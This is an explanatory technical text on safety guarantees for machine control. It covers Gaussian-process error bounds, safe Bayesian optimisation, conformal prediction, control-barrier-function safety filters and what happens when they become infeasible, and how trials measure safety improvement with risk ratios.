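With 100 recordings, the chance of seeing at least one stop below the bound is 1% in the next stop, 50% in the next 100 and 91% in the next 1,000. The formula also does not limit how far below the bound a stop may fall. If all the recordings come from dry roads, they provide no evidence about wet roads.

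### Gaussian-process intervals

A Gaussian process is a model that gives each input a predicted value and a standard deviation that grows with distance from the data. Its kernel $k(x, x')$ is a function that describes how closely related the outputs at two inputs are. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, $e^{-(x-x')^2/2\ell^2}$, which falls from 1 towards 0 as the inputs move apart. The length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly it falls.

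Let $y$ be the list of measured values, $K$ the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of measured inputs, $k_x$ the list of kernel values between a new input $x$ and the measured ones, and $\lambda$ the assumed noise variance. The prediction and its variance are

$$\mu(x) = k_x^{\top}(K + \lambda I)^{-1}y, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_x^{\top}(K + \lambda I)^{-1}k_x$$

With a single noise-free measurement $y$ and a kernel value of 0.6 between its location and $x$, the prediction at $x$ is $0.6y$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{1 - 0.36} = 0.8$.

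The error bound is then the interval $\mu(x) \pm \beta\sigma(x)$, and the designer has to choose $\beta$. If the unknown function were a random draw from the Gaussian process, the interval with $\beta = 2$ would contain its value at any one input with about 95% probability. But a real machine has one fixed response, and a safety proof requires the interval to hold at every input at once. The designer therefore has to assume a limit on how irregular the function can be.

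The usual limit is on the function's norm in the kernel's function space, which mathematicians call a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. This space consists of weighted sums of kernel bumps, $f = \sum_i a_i k(\cdot, x_i)$, and the limits of such sums. The norm of a sum is

$$\|f\|^2 = \sum_i \sum_j a_i a_j k(x_i, x_j)$$

A single bump of height 3 has a norm of 3, and functions that rise and fall sharply have larger norms. Without noise, the prediction error at $x$ is the inner product of $f$ with a function whose norm is exactly $\sigma(x)$. An inner product can't exceed the product of the two norms, so

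$$|f(x) - \mu(x)| \le \|f\|\,\sigma(x)$$

and $\beta = \|f\|$ is large enough. No smaller value works for every function with that norm. A function of norm 10 can agree with all the measurements and still lie ten standard deviations from the prediction somewhere else.

Noise adds a second term. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, take a formula that a computer can evaluate from results in a doctoral thesis of 2012. It amounts to

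$$\beta = \|f\| + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{\ln\det\left(I + K/\lambda\right) + 2\ln(1/\delta)}$$

where $R$ limits the size of the noise. With this $\beta$, the interval holds at all inputs and after every measurement with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$.

The designer can compute or estimate everything in the formula except $\|f\|$, because $f$ is the unknown function. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of writing this norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into an upper bound. Some need exact values of the function and give only lower bounds. Another expresses the norm as an energy that penalises rapid oscillation, which helps intuition but doesn't give a number.

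### How often β = 2 fails

The evidence on what happens in practice comes from safe Bayesian optimisation, which tunes a machine by trial and error. Each trial runs the machine with one setting, such as a controller parameter, and measures its performance $f$. The method looks for the best setting in few trials and must avoid any setting whose performance is below a threshold $f_{\min}$, since it might damage the machine. It chooses one setting for a whole trial, whereas a safety filter chooses a command at each instant, but the safety of both depends on the same kind of interval.

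The best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, dates from 2015. It starts from a few settings that the user knows to be safe. To check a new setting, it takes the lower end of the confidence interval for performance at a safe setting and subtracts the most that performance can drop between the two. The new setting counts as safe if the result is at least $f_{\min}$. SafeOpt then tries the setting with the widest interval among those that might be the best or might enlarge the safe region.

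SafeOpt's safety proof requires a valid $\beta$. As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every implementation before theirs replaced it with a rule of thumb, typically a constant of 2, 3 or 4. They acknowledge that robots have run successfully with such constants, but the safety proof doesn't apply to those runs.

Fiedler and colleagues first tested the interval alone. They generated 100 random functions on the range from −2 to 2, each with a norm of 10, and drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements for each function. The Gaussian process had the correct kernel and length scale. With $\beta = 2$, the true function left the interval at one or more points in 27% of the data sets on average. The formula would have given a $\beta$ above 10.

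That failure rate had a standard deviation of 39 percentage points, which is only possible if the failures were concentrated in some of the functions. For those functions, the interval would fail on most data sets, so collecting a new one would seldom help. The measurements came only from inputs between 0 and 1, so some of the failures may have been in the part of the range without data.

They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. The table compares $\beta = 2$ with the formula, using an assumed norm that was too low, correct or too high. The last row shows their own alternative. Performance is the share of the possible improvement over $f_{\min}$ that the algorithm achieved, and all figures are percentages.

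| Version | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 2$ | 3.95 | 28.6 | 1.9 | 88.8 |
| Formula, norm 2.5 | 0.86 | 13.4 | 3.2 | 88.8 |
| Formula, norm 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.4 | 82.5 |
| Formula, norm 20 | 0 | 0 | 68.3 | 76.7 |
| Slope limit | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 90.9 |

With $\beta = 2$, about one run in 25 tried an unsafe setting, far less often than the interval failed in the first test. A wrong interval causes a violation only if its lower end at a setting already counted as safe is so high that it leads SafeOpt to accept an unsafe setting and then try it. But users can't tell in advance whether their machine resembles an average function or the worst one, where more than a quarter of the runs had a violation. They can't find out by tuning $\beta$ on the machine either, because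 the tuning runs would also have to be safe.

The formula also fails if its inputs are wrong. With an assumed norm of 2.5, the permitted failure probability was 1%, but 13% of runs on the worst function had a violation. Violations also occurred when Fiedler and colleagues made the length scale four times too long.

### A limit on the slope

Fiedler and colleagues therefore propose to base safety on two quantities that engineers already use. One is a Lipschitz constant $L$, the steepest slope the performance function can have. The other is $E$, the largest possible measurement error. After a measurement $y$ at setting $x$, their algorithm, called LoSBO, accepts a new setting $x'$ as safe if

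$$y - E - L\,|x - x'| \ge f_{\min}$$

The guarantee holds because the true performance at $x$ is at least $y - E$ and can drop by at most $L\,|x - x'|$ between $x$ and $x'$. This argument doesn't involve probability. The Gaussian process is still used to choose which of the safe settings to try next, so a poor choice of $\beta$ can waste trials but can't make them unsafe.

Suppose measured performance is 3, with $f_{\min} = 1$, $E = 0.2$ and $L = 4$. The algorithm may move by up to 1.8/4 = 0.45. If the true slope is 6, performance at the new setting could be as low as 3 − 0.2 − 2.7 = 0.1, well below the threshold of 1. The guarantee depends on $L$ as heavily as SafeOpt's guarantee depends on the norm.

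In the experiments, LoSBO had no violations and the best performance in the table. The absence of violations was expected, because the proof rules them out when $L$ and $E$ are correct. Fiedler and colleagues computed $L$ from the true function, added 10%, and drew the noise from a known interval. The high performance is more informative. LoSBO chose its trials with an optimistic $\beta = 2$, which did no harm because safety didn't depend on it. There is no proof that LoSBO always explores well, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it doesn't on some functions.

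*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests deriving $L$ from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and says that practitioners have to judge the assumption case by case. Controllers are difficult because performance can change abruptly where a system becomes unstable. Consider a system whose state is multiplied by a constant $a$ at every step. With $a = 0.9999$, the state shrinks to about 0.00005 of its original size in 100,000 steps. With $a = 1.0001$, it grows 22,000-fold. If performance depends on the final state, a valid $L$ must be large enough to cover that jump, and would therefore permit only tiny parameter changes even where the function is flat.

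### Estimating the norm from data

In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues object that $L$ and $E$ are usually unknown too, and that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as the norm. They keep the Gaussian-process interval and estimate the norm during the optimisation.

After each trial, the algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far and sorts them by norm. It discards some of the largest norms, up to a limit set by a binomial formula, and uses the largest one left as the bound. For a 90% probability that the bound is high enough, and 99% confidence in that statement, the limit is nearly 80 of the 1,000. A neural network also predicts the norm, but the algorithm uses its prediction only to make the bound more cautious. A further refinement estimates separate norms for small regions around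 the measurements, because a function may be smooth where the algorithm is exploring and irregular elsewhere.

In a test on 200 artificial functions, the bound was too low for two, although the theorem would have allowed about 20. In a one-dimensional example with a true norm of 5, SafeOpt made unsafe trials with an assumed norm of 1 and failed to find the best setting with an assumed norm of 25. The new algorithm found the best setting without an unsafe trial. On a real Furuta pendulum, which balances on a motor-driven rotating arm, it improved two controller parameters in 30 trials, all safe.

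The theorem assumes that the true function's norm and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues concede that nobody knows the distribution that real functions come from, and that their method therefore imposes a prior belief on the unknown function. They generated the 200 test functions in much the same way as the 1,000 random ones, so the experiment hardly tested this assumption. If a real machine has a sharp drop in performance of a kind the random functions rarely have, the estimated norm will be too low, and measurements from the safe region may not reveal the problem. Even if the assumption holds, their settings guarantee safe optimisation with a probability of only 0.9 · 0.99, or about 89%.

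*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) describes an earlier version, which assumed instead that the random functions' norms are on average at least as large as the true function's norm. That assumption also concerns how the random functions compare with the true one.

For a machine that must not fail even once, a slope limit seems a better basis for a safety guarantee. Engineers can express the limit in physical units, compare it with a simulation and debate whether it is large enough. They can't use these methods to judge whether random kernel functions resemble their machine's behavior.

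### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns recorded errors into a bound without assuming a norm, a slope or a normal distribution. The engineer collects $n$ errors on data that the model was not trained on, sorts them and uses the $k$-th smallest as the bound, where

$$k = \lceil (1 - \delta)(n + 1) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 errors and a permitted miss rate $\delta$ of 5%, this is the 95th smallest.

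The method assumes that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the recorded errors and the new one is equally probable. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the bound. Using the largest recorded error as the bound is the special case $k = n$. A miss rate of one in a thousand requires at least 999 recordings, because with fewer recordings, $k$ exceeds $n$ and the method gives no finite bound.

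Successive errors of a moving machine are not exchangeable, because each error usually resembles the one just before it, and a machine running with the filter visits different states from those in the recordings.

Even with exchangeable errors, the 95% is an average over all the sets of recordings that the engineer might have collected, and some sets produce a bound that covers fewer errors. With 99 recordings, there is a 17% chance that the bound will cover less than 93% of future errors.

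A 95% error bound also averages over situations. Suppose a car spends 96% of its time on open road, where its distance errors never exceed 0.1 m, and 4% close to obstacles, where it always overestimates the distance by 0.5 m. With plenty of data, a 95% bound will be at most 0.1 m. It covers at least 95% of all errors but none of those near obstacles. A switching filter with a 0.1 m margin would brake 0.4 m too late every time and hit the obstacle at $\sqrt{10 \cdot 0.4} = 2$ m/s.

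The engineer can calculate a separate bound for states near obstacles, which requires at least 19 recordings from those states for a 5% miss rate. But that miss rate is still an average over all states near obstacles. A bound for each individual state would require many recordings of that state, and most states never occur twice.

### A filter that adapts its bound

Adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts its bound after every miss, does not need exchangeable errors. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, published in April 2026, builds it into a switching filter called ACoFi, which uses a network to estimate a safety value for each state and command. After each step, the filter uses the new observation to revise this estimate. If the revised estimate is lower, the filter records the difference as an error. It subtracts a high percentile of all past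 errors from its next estimate and switches to the backup controller if the result is below a threshold.

Each time the error exceeds its bound, the percentile rises. After several such misses in quick succession, the bound becomes infinite and the backup controller takes over immediately. If the estimates have been good for long enough, the filter subtracts nothing.

For the settings in the paper's car simulation, a target miss rate of 20% and a step size of 0.05, and if the adjustable rate starts at its target, the theorem limits the share of misses over $T$ steps to

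$$0.2 + \frac{17}{T}$$

In a run of 600 steps, at most 22.8% of the steps can be misses, whatever the disturbances.

The paper calls this a soft safety guarantee rather than a hard one. It permits a miss in one of every five steps, and the misses may come at the worst moments. A miss concerns only the network's safety value, so the filter records no error if the network rates a dangerous state as safe both before and after the step. The theorem also does not certify the backup controller, which is only the safest one the network could find.

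In the first simulation, a car used overhead images to drive to a goal past two obstacles that its nominal controller ignored. Random disturbances to speed and steering, absent from the training data, made the network's estimates less reliable. Over 16 runs of about 600 steps, the safety value fell below the threshold in an average of 17.8 steps without a filter, 3.4 with a fixed switching threshold and 2.4 with ACoFi. Without disturbances, the averages were 15.0, 1.2 and 0.

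In the second simulation, a car had to reach a series of goals among fixed and movable obstacles. The network's safety value was negative, meaning unsafe, in 287 of 1,000 steps without a filter and in 140 with the fixed threshold. With ACoFi, it was negative in 54 steps at a target miss rate of 50% and in 20 at a target of 10%. The car reached 5.9 goals per run without a filter, 1.2 with the fixed threshold, and 0.8 with ACoFi at the 10% target. The counts of unsafe steps rely on the network's own values, so they do not show how often the car hit something.

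### From one step to a whole run

If a bound holds with 99.9% probability at each step, and failures at different steps are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 steps is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} = 0.63$$

Real errors tend to persist, so failures tend to cluster. If they always came in blocks of 100 steps, the average number of failed steps would stay the same, but the chance of any failure in the run would fall to about 1%. At 20 checks a second, each block would last five seconds, long enough for a car to hit something. A designer who doesn't know how the errors depend on each other can only bound the chance of any failure by adding up the probabilities of the steps. For 1,000 steps at 0.1% each, that bound is 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

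*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses this addition in a filter that learns the dynamics with Gaussian processes. Like model predictive shielding, the filter simulates the backup controller before passing a command, but it also puts an uncertainty region around each predicted state. It passes the command only if all these regions are safe and the last one lies inside a set in which the backup controller can keep the system.

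Goodall and Belardinelli tested the method on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables, and permitted a failure probability of 0.0001 at each step. This adds up to 10% over a run of 1,000 steps, so the guaranteed probability of a run without failure is 90%. They observed no failures in the trained system, but the filter intervened at every step, so the backup controller chose every action. They attribute this to the weakness of the linear backup controller and the small set of states in which they could verify it.

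If errors follow a normal distribution, reducing the allowed failure probability widens the interval only slightly. For a one-sided limit, a failure probability of 0.001 requires 3.1 standard deviations, 0.0001 requires 3.7 and 0.00001 requires 4.3. By comparison, the margin for the Kalman filter described earlier became 3.2 times as wide for every tenfold reduction in failure probability.

The narrow intervals depend on the far tails of the distribution, which are hard to check. To be 99% confident that the probability of failure is below one in 100,000, an engineer needs about 460,000 independent trials without a failure. Goodall and Belardinelli's theorem also assumes that departures from the normal distribution are negligible and that the Gaussian processes are well calibrated. They found empirically that the first assumption broadly held in most of their tasks, but poor calibration led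 to violations early in training. They also use the number of standard deviations appropriate for a single limit at a single instant, so a check that covers several limits and up to 100 predicted steps could fail more often than the stated tolerance.

### The cost of a wider bound

The simplest protection against an error larger than expected is a wider bound. In the SafeOpt experiments, doubling the assumed norm from its correct value of 10 raised the share of runs that never started exploring from 30% to 68%, because the intervals were too wide for the algorithm to certify any new setting. Even with the correct norm, performance was six percentage points lower than with the unproven $\beta = 2$. Users who don't know what a normal value for the norm is can't judge how much caution they are adding.

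The braking car shows the same trade-off in metres. Each row of the table gives the braking the designer assumes and what happens when a car with the switching filter is travelling at 6 m/s on a road that allows braking of 4 m/s².

| Assumed braking (m/s²) | Distance at which the filter must brake (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | Hits the obstacle at 2.7 m/s |
| 4.5 | 4.0 | Hits the obstacle at 2.0 m/s |
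| 4 | 4.5 | Stops at the obstacle |
| 3 | 6.0 | Stops 1.5 m short |
| 2 | 9.0 | Starts outside the safe set |

Assuming a braking deceleration of 3 m/s² prevents the collision but leaves 1.5 m of usable road unused, or 2.4 m when the road is dry. In a narrow car park, that margin might keep the car from ever reaching its space.

If the assumed maximum deceleration is 2 m/s², no command satisfies the filter's condition. The car starts 8 m from the obstacle, and the model predicts that it needs 9 m to stop, so $h$ is −1 m before the car has moved. The barrier-function filter with $\alpha = 2$ would require a deceleration of 2.7 m/s², which is more than the assumed maximum. The real car needs only 4.5 m to stop.

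## When no safe command is available

Sometimes no command within the machine's limits satisfies the condition set by a barrier-function filter. The car whose designer assumed only 2 m/s² of braking had this problem from the start, and a car with better brakes can run into it in several ways.

### How the commands run out

The actuators may be too weak to satisfy the barrier condition. Suppose the filter limits braking to 4 m/s² to account for a wet road, but its barrier function still assumes 5 m/s². At 6 m/s, the condition requires more than 4 m/s² of braking once $h$ falls below 0.6 m, so the optimisation has no solution.

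A disturbance may already have pushed the state out of the safe set. If a box falls off a van and lands 3 m in front of the car, $h$ drops to −0.6 m at once. With $\alpha = 2$, the condition requires braking at 6 m/s², but the car can brake at only 5 m/s².

The margin for uncertainty can also rule out every command. With a margin of 0.2 m/s, the condition is $dh/dt \ge -2h + 0.2$. In the model, full braking keeps $h$ constant, so below $h = 0.1$ m no command meets the condition, even though the car can still stop if the model is right. Learned models make this problem worse because their uncertainty often grows with the size of the command. If we can't tell from the data whether the brake pedal slows the car or speeds it up, pressing it harder only lowers the worst-case value of $dh/dt$.

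Finally, two constraints may conflict. Suppose the car is travelling at 6 m/s, 4.8 m from an obstacle, so that $h = 1.2$ m and the filter has to brake at 3 m/s² or more. A second constraint protects the car from a lorry close behind by forbidding it to brake harder than 2 m/s². The filter needs an acceleration $a$ with

$$a \le -3 \quad \text{and} \quad a \ge -2$$

The car can satisfy either constraint easily, but not both. The best compromise is $a = -2.5$, which misses each limit by 0.5 m/s².

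### Measuring a conflict before it happens

In *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, Yang and He (2026) turn this compromise into a measure called the joint-feasibility margin. For each permitted command, they calculate how much room the tightest constraint leaves. The margin is the largest of these values, and some permitted command satisfies every constraint exactly when the margin is zero or more. For the car and the lorry, the margin is −0.5 m/s².

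In one simulation, a drone has to stay within 500 m of each of two radio stations, which are 200 m apart. It is 450 m from both and flying away at about 20 m/s, and it can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² along each axis. The best available command satisfies both constraints with 12 m/s² to spare, so an ordinary filter allows the drone to keep accelerating. Half a second later, no available command satisfies both, and the best one falls short by 0.19 m/s². The drone could still satisfy either constraint alone, with at least 0.15 m/s² to spare, by accelerating diagonally towards that station. But the sideways parts of the two diagonals point in opposite directions, so it can't do both.

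Their remedy is to predict the margin one step ahead for nine candidate commands, ranging from the ordinary filter's command to the one with the largest current margin. If any candidates keep the predicted margin above a chosen threshold, the method picks the one closest to the ordinary command. In a simulated task with four drones, the ordinary filter ran out of safe commands after about 32 seconds in all 20 runs. The new method first intervened about 1.5 seconds earlier and completed the task every time. However, the 20 starting positions differed by at most 2 m in each direction, so the runs amount to little more than one scenario. There is also no proof that the margin will stay positive under the new method.

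Designers can sometimes rule out conflicts in advance. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) proves that upper and lower limits on several quantities are always compatible if the commands can influence each quantity independently and are themselves unlimited. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) points out that checking each constraint separately is not enough to rule out conflicts. In *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025), two constraints can conflict only when the thrust lines up exactly with an obstacle. The quadrotor can leave such a state immediately, but the filter has to relax one constraint while it does.

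### Slack

The most common response is to add a slack variable $\delta$, which permits a breach of the condition at a price:

$$\min_{u,\,\delta} \; \|u - u_{\text{nominal}}\|^2 + \rho\,\delta^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h - \delta$$

This problem always has a solution, but the solution may be unsafe. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* therefore limits its theoretical claims to steps where the slack is zero or has a known bound. Using that bound as $\varepsilon$ in the $\varepsilon/\alpha$ formula gives a limit on the depth of the excursion, but the designer seldom knows the bound in advance.

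With a squared penalty, the filter uses some slack even when it doesn't need any. Suppose the car wants to coast, the lorry is gone, and the obstacle still requires 3 m/s² of braking. If we measure the slack in m/s² of missing braking, the filter minimises $(3 - \delta)^2 + \rho\delta^2$, which gives

$$\delta = \frac{3}{1 + \rho}$$

With $\rho = 9$, the filter brakes at 2.7 m/s² although the car could brake at 5. If the penalty is $\rho\delta$ instead of $\rho\delta^2$, the slack is exactly zero once $\rho$ reaches 6. Such a penalty is called exact because a large enough weight leaves slack only where the original problem has no solution.

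The squared form is nevertheless common. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses it to handle actuator limits, and also uses the amount of slack as a signal for balancing performance against safety. *V-OCBF* (2025) also uses the squared form but reports that the slack stayed close to zero in its experiments, which it attributes to a learned barrier function that already takes the actuator limits into account.

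When constraints conflict, their weights determine which one is relaxed. With large and equal weights, the car between the obstacle and the lorry brakes at 2.5 m/s². If the weight on the obstacle constraint is nine times the weight on the lorry constraint, the car brakes at 2.9 m/s². By choosing the weights, the designer decides, perhaps without noticing, how to divide the risk between a collision in front and one behind.

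One form of slack preserves the proof. *Time-Varying Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety in Unmapped and Dynamic Environments* (2024) multiplies the slack by the value of the barrier function, which in effect lets the filter change $\alpha$ when necessary. At the boundary, where $h = 0$, the slack has no effect, so the filter still requires $dh/dt \ge 0$. The proof therefore holds only if an admissible command exists at the boundary.

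### Clipping and backup controllers

A simpler response is to ignore the actuator limits in the optimisation and then clip the result to what the machine can deliver. This does no harm for a car with a single command. If the filter computes 6 m/s² of braking and the car can manage only 5, clipping still gives the hardest braking available.

With two commands, clipping can cause an avoidable breach. Suppose the condition is $3u_1 + u_2 \ge 6$, both nominal commands are zero, and neither command can exceed 1.6. Without the limits, the solution closest to the nominal commands is $(1.8, 0.6)$. Clipping changes it to $(1.6, 0.6)$, which gives only 5.4, although $(1.6, 1.2)$ is within the limits and gives exactly 6. The invariance proof applies to the command that the machine executes, so it holds after clipping only if the clipped command still meets the condition.

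If the system switches to a backup controller, the safety proof still holds as long as the state is in the set where that controller is known to be safe. Outside that set, the controller can only limit the damage. Switching is the right response when the uncertainty margin has ruled out every command but the car can still stop. The backup controller must satisfy all the constraints. Full braking, for example, would satisfy the obstacle constraint but exceed the lorry's limit by 3 m/s².

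### Driving the system back

When no plan satisfies the constraints, predictive filters usually allow slack at every step and look for the plan with the least total slack. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, explain why this may not bring the system back to safety. Suppose the best plan satisfies the constraints now but breaches one by 0.02 five steps later. After one step, the rest of the plan contains the same breach, now four steps away. The total slack need not shrink, so there is no proof that the filter will ever find a plan without a breach.

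They make two changes. First, as in their 2018 filter, they tighten the constraints slightly more at each step of the plan, for example by 0.005. As the breach moves one step closer, its constraint loosens by 0.005, so the same plan now needs a slack of only 0.015. Second, at the end of the plan, they use a barrier function that some permitted command can always improve from nearby states outside the terminal set, and they give the slack there a large weight. Together, the changes ensure that the minimum total slack falls at every step until it reaches zero.

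They call this minimum total a predictive control barrier function. At each step, the filter computes the minimum, then considers only the plans that need no more slack than that and chooses the one whose command is closest to the nominal command. When no slack is needed, the filter behaves like an ordinary predictive filter with slightly tighter constraints.

The theorem guarantees recovery only from states where the minimum total is below a certain threshold. It also assumes an exact model and no further disturbances. Under these conditions the state will approach the safe set, but the theorem does not limit how long this takes. Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the method on an unstable system with two state variables and on a simulated car that had to stay within 2 m of a centre line. In both cases, every run they show from the edge of the recoverable region returned to the safe set. Solving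 the problem in real time is demanding, so *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) replaces the function with an explicit approximation.

Recovery is useful only if the machine still works after violating the constraint. A car that has strayed from its lane can steer back. But for the car with a box 3 m ahead, the plan with the least slack might be to drive 0.6 m into the box and then reverse out, even though the collision could disable the car.

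### Exploring when the model is too uncertain

When uncertainty has ruled out every command, a safe one may still exist, and the filter can try to find it. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) does this with a Gaussian process that learns the dynamics while the machine runs and gives lower and upper confidence bounds on $dh/dt$ for each command. As long as some command's lower bound satisfies the barrier condition with a margin of $\epsilon/2$, the filter works normally.

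When no command passes this test, the filter applies the one with the highest upper bound for a short time $\Delta t$, measures the result and updates the model. If the command increases $h$, the system moves away from danger. If not, the measurement lowers that command's upper bound, and the filter will probably try a different command next. Algorithms for bandit problems, in which a player must find the best of several unknown options by trying them, use the same rule.

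The proof limits how much clearance the exploration can use up. Suppose the filter needs at most $N$ measurements, the state moves at a speed of at most $L_{\dot{x}}$, and $h$ changes by at most $L_h$ per unit of distance. Exploration can then reduce $h$ by at most $N\,\Delta t\,L_h L_{\dot{x}}$. The system starts with a clearance of at least $\epsilon/L_\alpha$, where $L_\alpha$ plays the part of $\alpha$, so in outline the filter needs

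$$\Delta t < \frac{\epsilon}{L_\alpha L_h L_{\dot{x}} N}$$

(The paper prints this inequality the other way round, but its discussion and experiments require fast sampling.) If all three constants and $\epsilon$ are 1 and $N$ is 1,000, the filter must take a measurement every millisecond. Halving $\epsilon$ at least quadruples $N$, so the filter must sample at least eight times as fast.

The theorem guarantees safety with a chosen probability and needs neither a backup controller nor a prior model of the dynamics. But it assumes a known bound on the kernel norm, as SafeOpt does, and that in every state some permitted command satisfies the true barrier condition with a margin of at least $\epsilon$. The braking car has no margin at the boundary of its maximal safe set, and exploration cannot create one, because it improves knowledge of the dynamics without increasing the available braking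 force.

Capone and colleagues tested the method in two simulations with a measurement every 10 microseconds, 80 times the rate at which Zhang and colleagues could run the safety layer on a desktop computer. A car following another vehicle often had no certified command at first, but after about 6 seconds the filter had learned enough to stop exploring. For a quadrotor, this took about 2 seconds, after which it hovered in place for the rest of the run. Both stayed in their safe sets. In 100 further simulations of each system at various rates, failures occurred when sampling was slow, but fewer than with random exploration.

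### When the filter succeeds and harm occurs elsewhere

A filter can also find an admissible command every time, keep $h$ positive and still cause harm. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, study quantities that the barrier function leaves out. Their simplest example has three state variables:

$$\dot{x}_1 = x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = u, \qquad \dot{x}_3 = 3x_1 + x_2 + a x_3$$

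The constraint is $x_1 \ge 0$, and the filter enforces it by keeping both $x_1$ and $2x_1 + x_2$ non-negative. Their sum, $3x_1 + x_2$, therefore can't be negative either. If $a = 1$, then $\dot{x}_3 \ge x_3$, so a positive $x_3$ grows at least as fast as $e^t$, or 22,000-fold in ten seconds. The unfiltered controller brought $x_3$ down by making $3x_1 + x_2$ negative, which the filter prevents. If $a = -1$, $x_3$ tends to shrink by itself, and the filter doesn't cause this growth.

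Choi and colleagues call $x_3$ an internal state. For linear systems with one command, their guarantee of a bounded state depends on the minimum-phase condition, which they show holds only if the internal states are stable without any help. For nonlinear systems, a suitable controller may be able to stabilise the internal states while obeying the barrier condition, but only if the filter lets $h$ change quickly enough. In one simulation, a cart had to keep a pole within 60 degrees of upright. An ordinary filter kept the pole within the limit but let the cart drift away. A controller designed to stop the drift failed when the filter's rate constant, which corresponds to $\alpha$, was 2 and succeeded when it was 10. The analysis assumes unlimited commands, and real limits could make stabilisation harder.

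The filter can use a second command to stabilise the internal state, but this adds a condition that may conflict with the barrier condition. *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) notes that such a filter may have no solution without slack, and that slack removes the guarantee of safety and stability.

A filter can also stop a machine before it reaches its goal. Suppose a robot is heading for a goal on the far side of a round pillar. The filter removes the part of its motion that points into the pillar, so a robot aimed at the pillar's centre stops. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a given safe set, the positions of these stopping points don't depend on the choice of $h$ or $\alpha$, so tuning them will not remove the problem. For systems with two state variables and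 a bounded unsafe region, the number of such points is odd, so there is always at least one. Some stop only machines that arrive from certain exact directions, but others attract the machine from all nearby states. The robot never hits the pillar, but stopping may itself be dangerous in some places, such as on a level crossing.

The same applies to any hazard the designer left out of the safe set, such as the lorry behind the braking car. Even if the lorry hits the car, the filter will log a positive $h$ and a solution at every step, so counting excursions or infeasible steps won't reveal the problem. Adding the lorry to the specification brings back the conflict between braking at 3 m/s² and braking at no more than 2 m/s². The filter still can't satisfy both constraints, but engineers can see the conflict in simulation and change the design, for instance by making the car slow down earlier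 when a lorry is close behind.

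## How much filters improve safety in trials

A filter that brakes hard for an obstacle may prevent one collision but cause another if a lorry is close behind the car. Researchers running a trial therefore have to count both the violations the filter causes and those it prevents. Both counts require knowing what would have happened without the filter.

### The risk ratio

To measure safety improvement, engineers run the same controller with and without the filter, on the same tasks and with the same disturbances. If they tested the unfiltered car in the rain and the filtered car on a dry day, they would credit the filter with the effect of the dry road. The usual measure is the risk ratio:

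$$R = \frac{\text{violations with the filter}}{\text{violations without the filter}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the filter makes no difference overall, and a ratio above 1 means it makes the system more dangerous.

Suppose a controller has 100 violations in 1,000 unfiltered runs, and engineers repeat the same runs with the filter on. The filter prevents 90 of the violations but causes 4 new ones in runs that were safe before. That leaves 14 violations instead of 100, so the risk ratio is 0.14. The 10 violations that the filter failed to prevent contribute 0.10, the unresolved risk, and the 4 that it caused contribute 0.04, the induced risk.

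Engineers can't tell from the totals alone how many violations the filter failed to prevent and how many it caused. A filter that prevented all 100 violations and caused 14 new ones would also have a ratio of 0.14, but it would need a different repair. To separate the two risks, engineers have to compare each run with the filter to the same run without it. This is easy in a simulation, which can repeat the same starting state and disturbances exactly, but very difficult on a real machine.

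The ratio also depends on how dangerous the nominal controller is. Let $b$ be the share of unfiltered runs with a violation, $u$ the share of those violations that the filter fails to prevent, and $c$ the share of safe runs in which it causes one. Then

$$R = u + c\,\frac{1-b}{b}$$

In the example, $b = 0.1$, $u = 0.1$ and $c = 4/900$. If a better controller has violations in 5 of 1,000 runs while $u$ and $c$ stay the same, the induced part of the ratio grows from 0.04 to 0.88, and the ratio becomes 0.98. The filter still prevents 90% of the original violations, but it causes almost as many new ones.

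### Collision avoidance in aviation

Aviation engineers use the risk ratio to evaluate the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft and instructs the pilot to take action, such as climbing or descending, when a collision threatens. Like a safety filter, TCAS is meant to correct an unsafe course at the last moment, but it is not strictly a filter because the pilot has to carry out the instruction. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (2009), the US Federal Aviation Administration has required TCAS II on air carrier aircraft with more than 30 passenger seats since 30 December 1993.

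Jet transport aircraft now have about one mid-air collision in 650 million flight hours, nearly a hundred times fewer than in 1970. But air traffic control and pilot training also improved over that period, so accident statistics don't show how much of the decline is due to TCAS.

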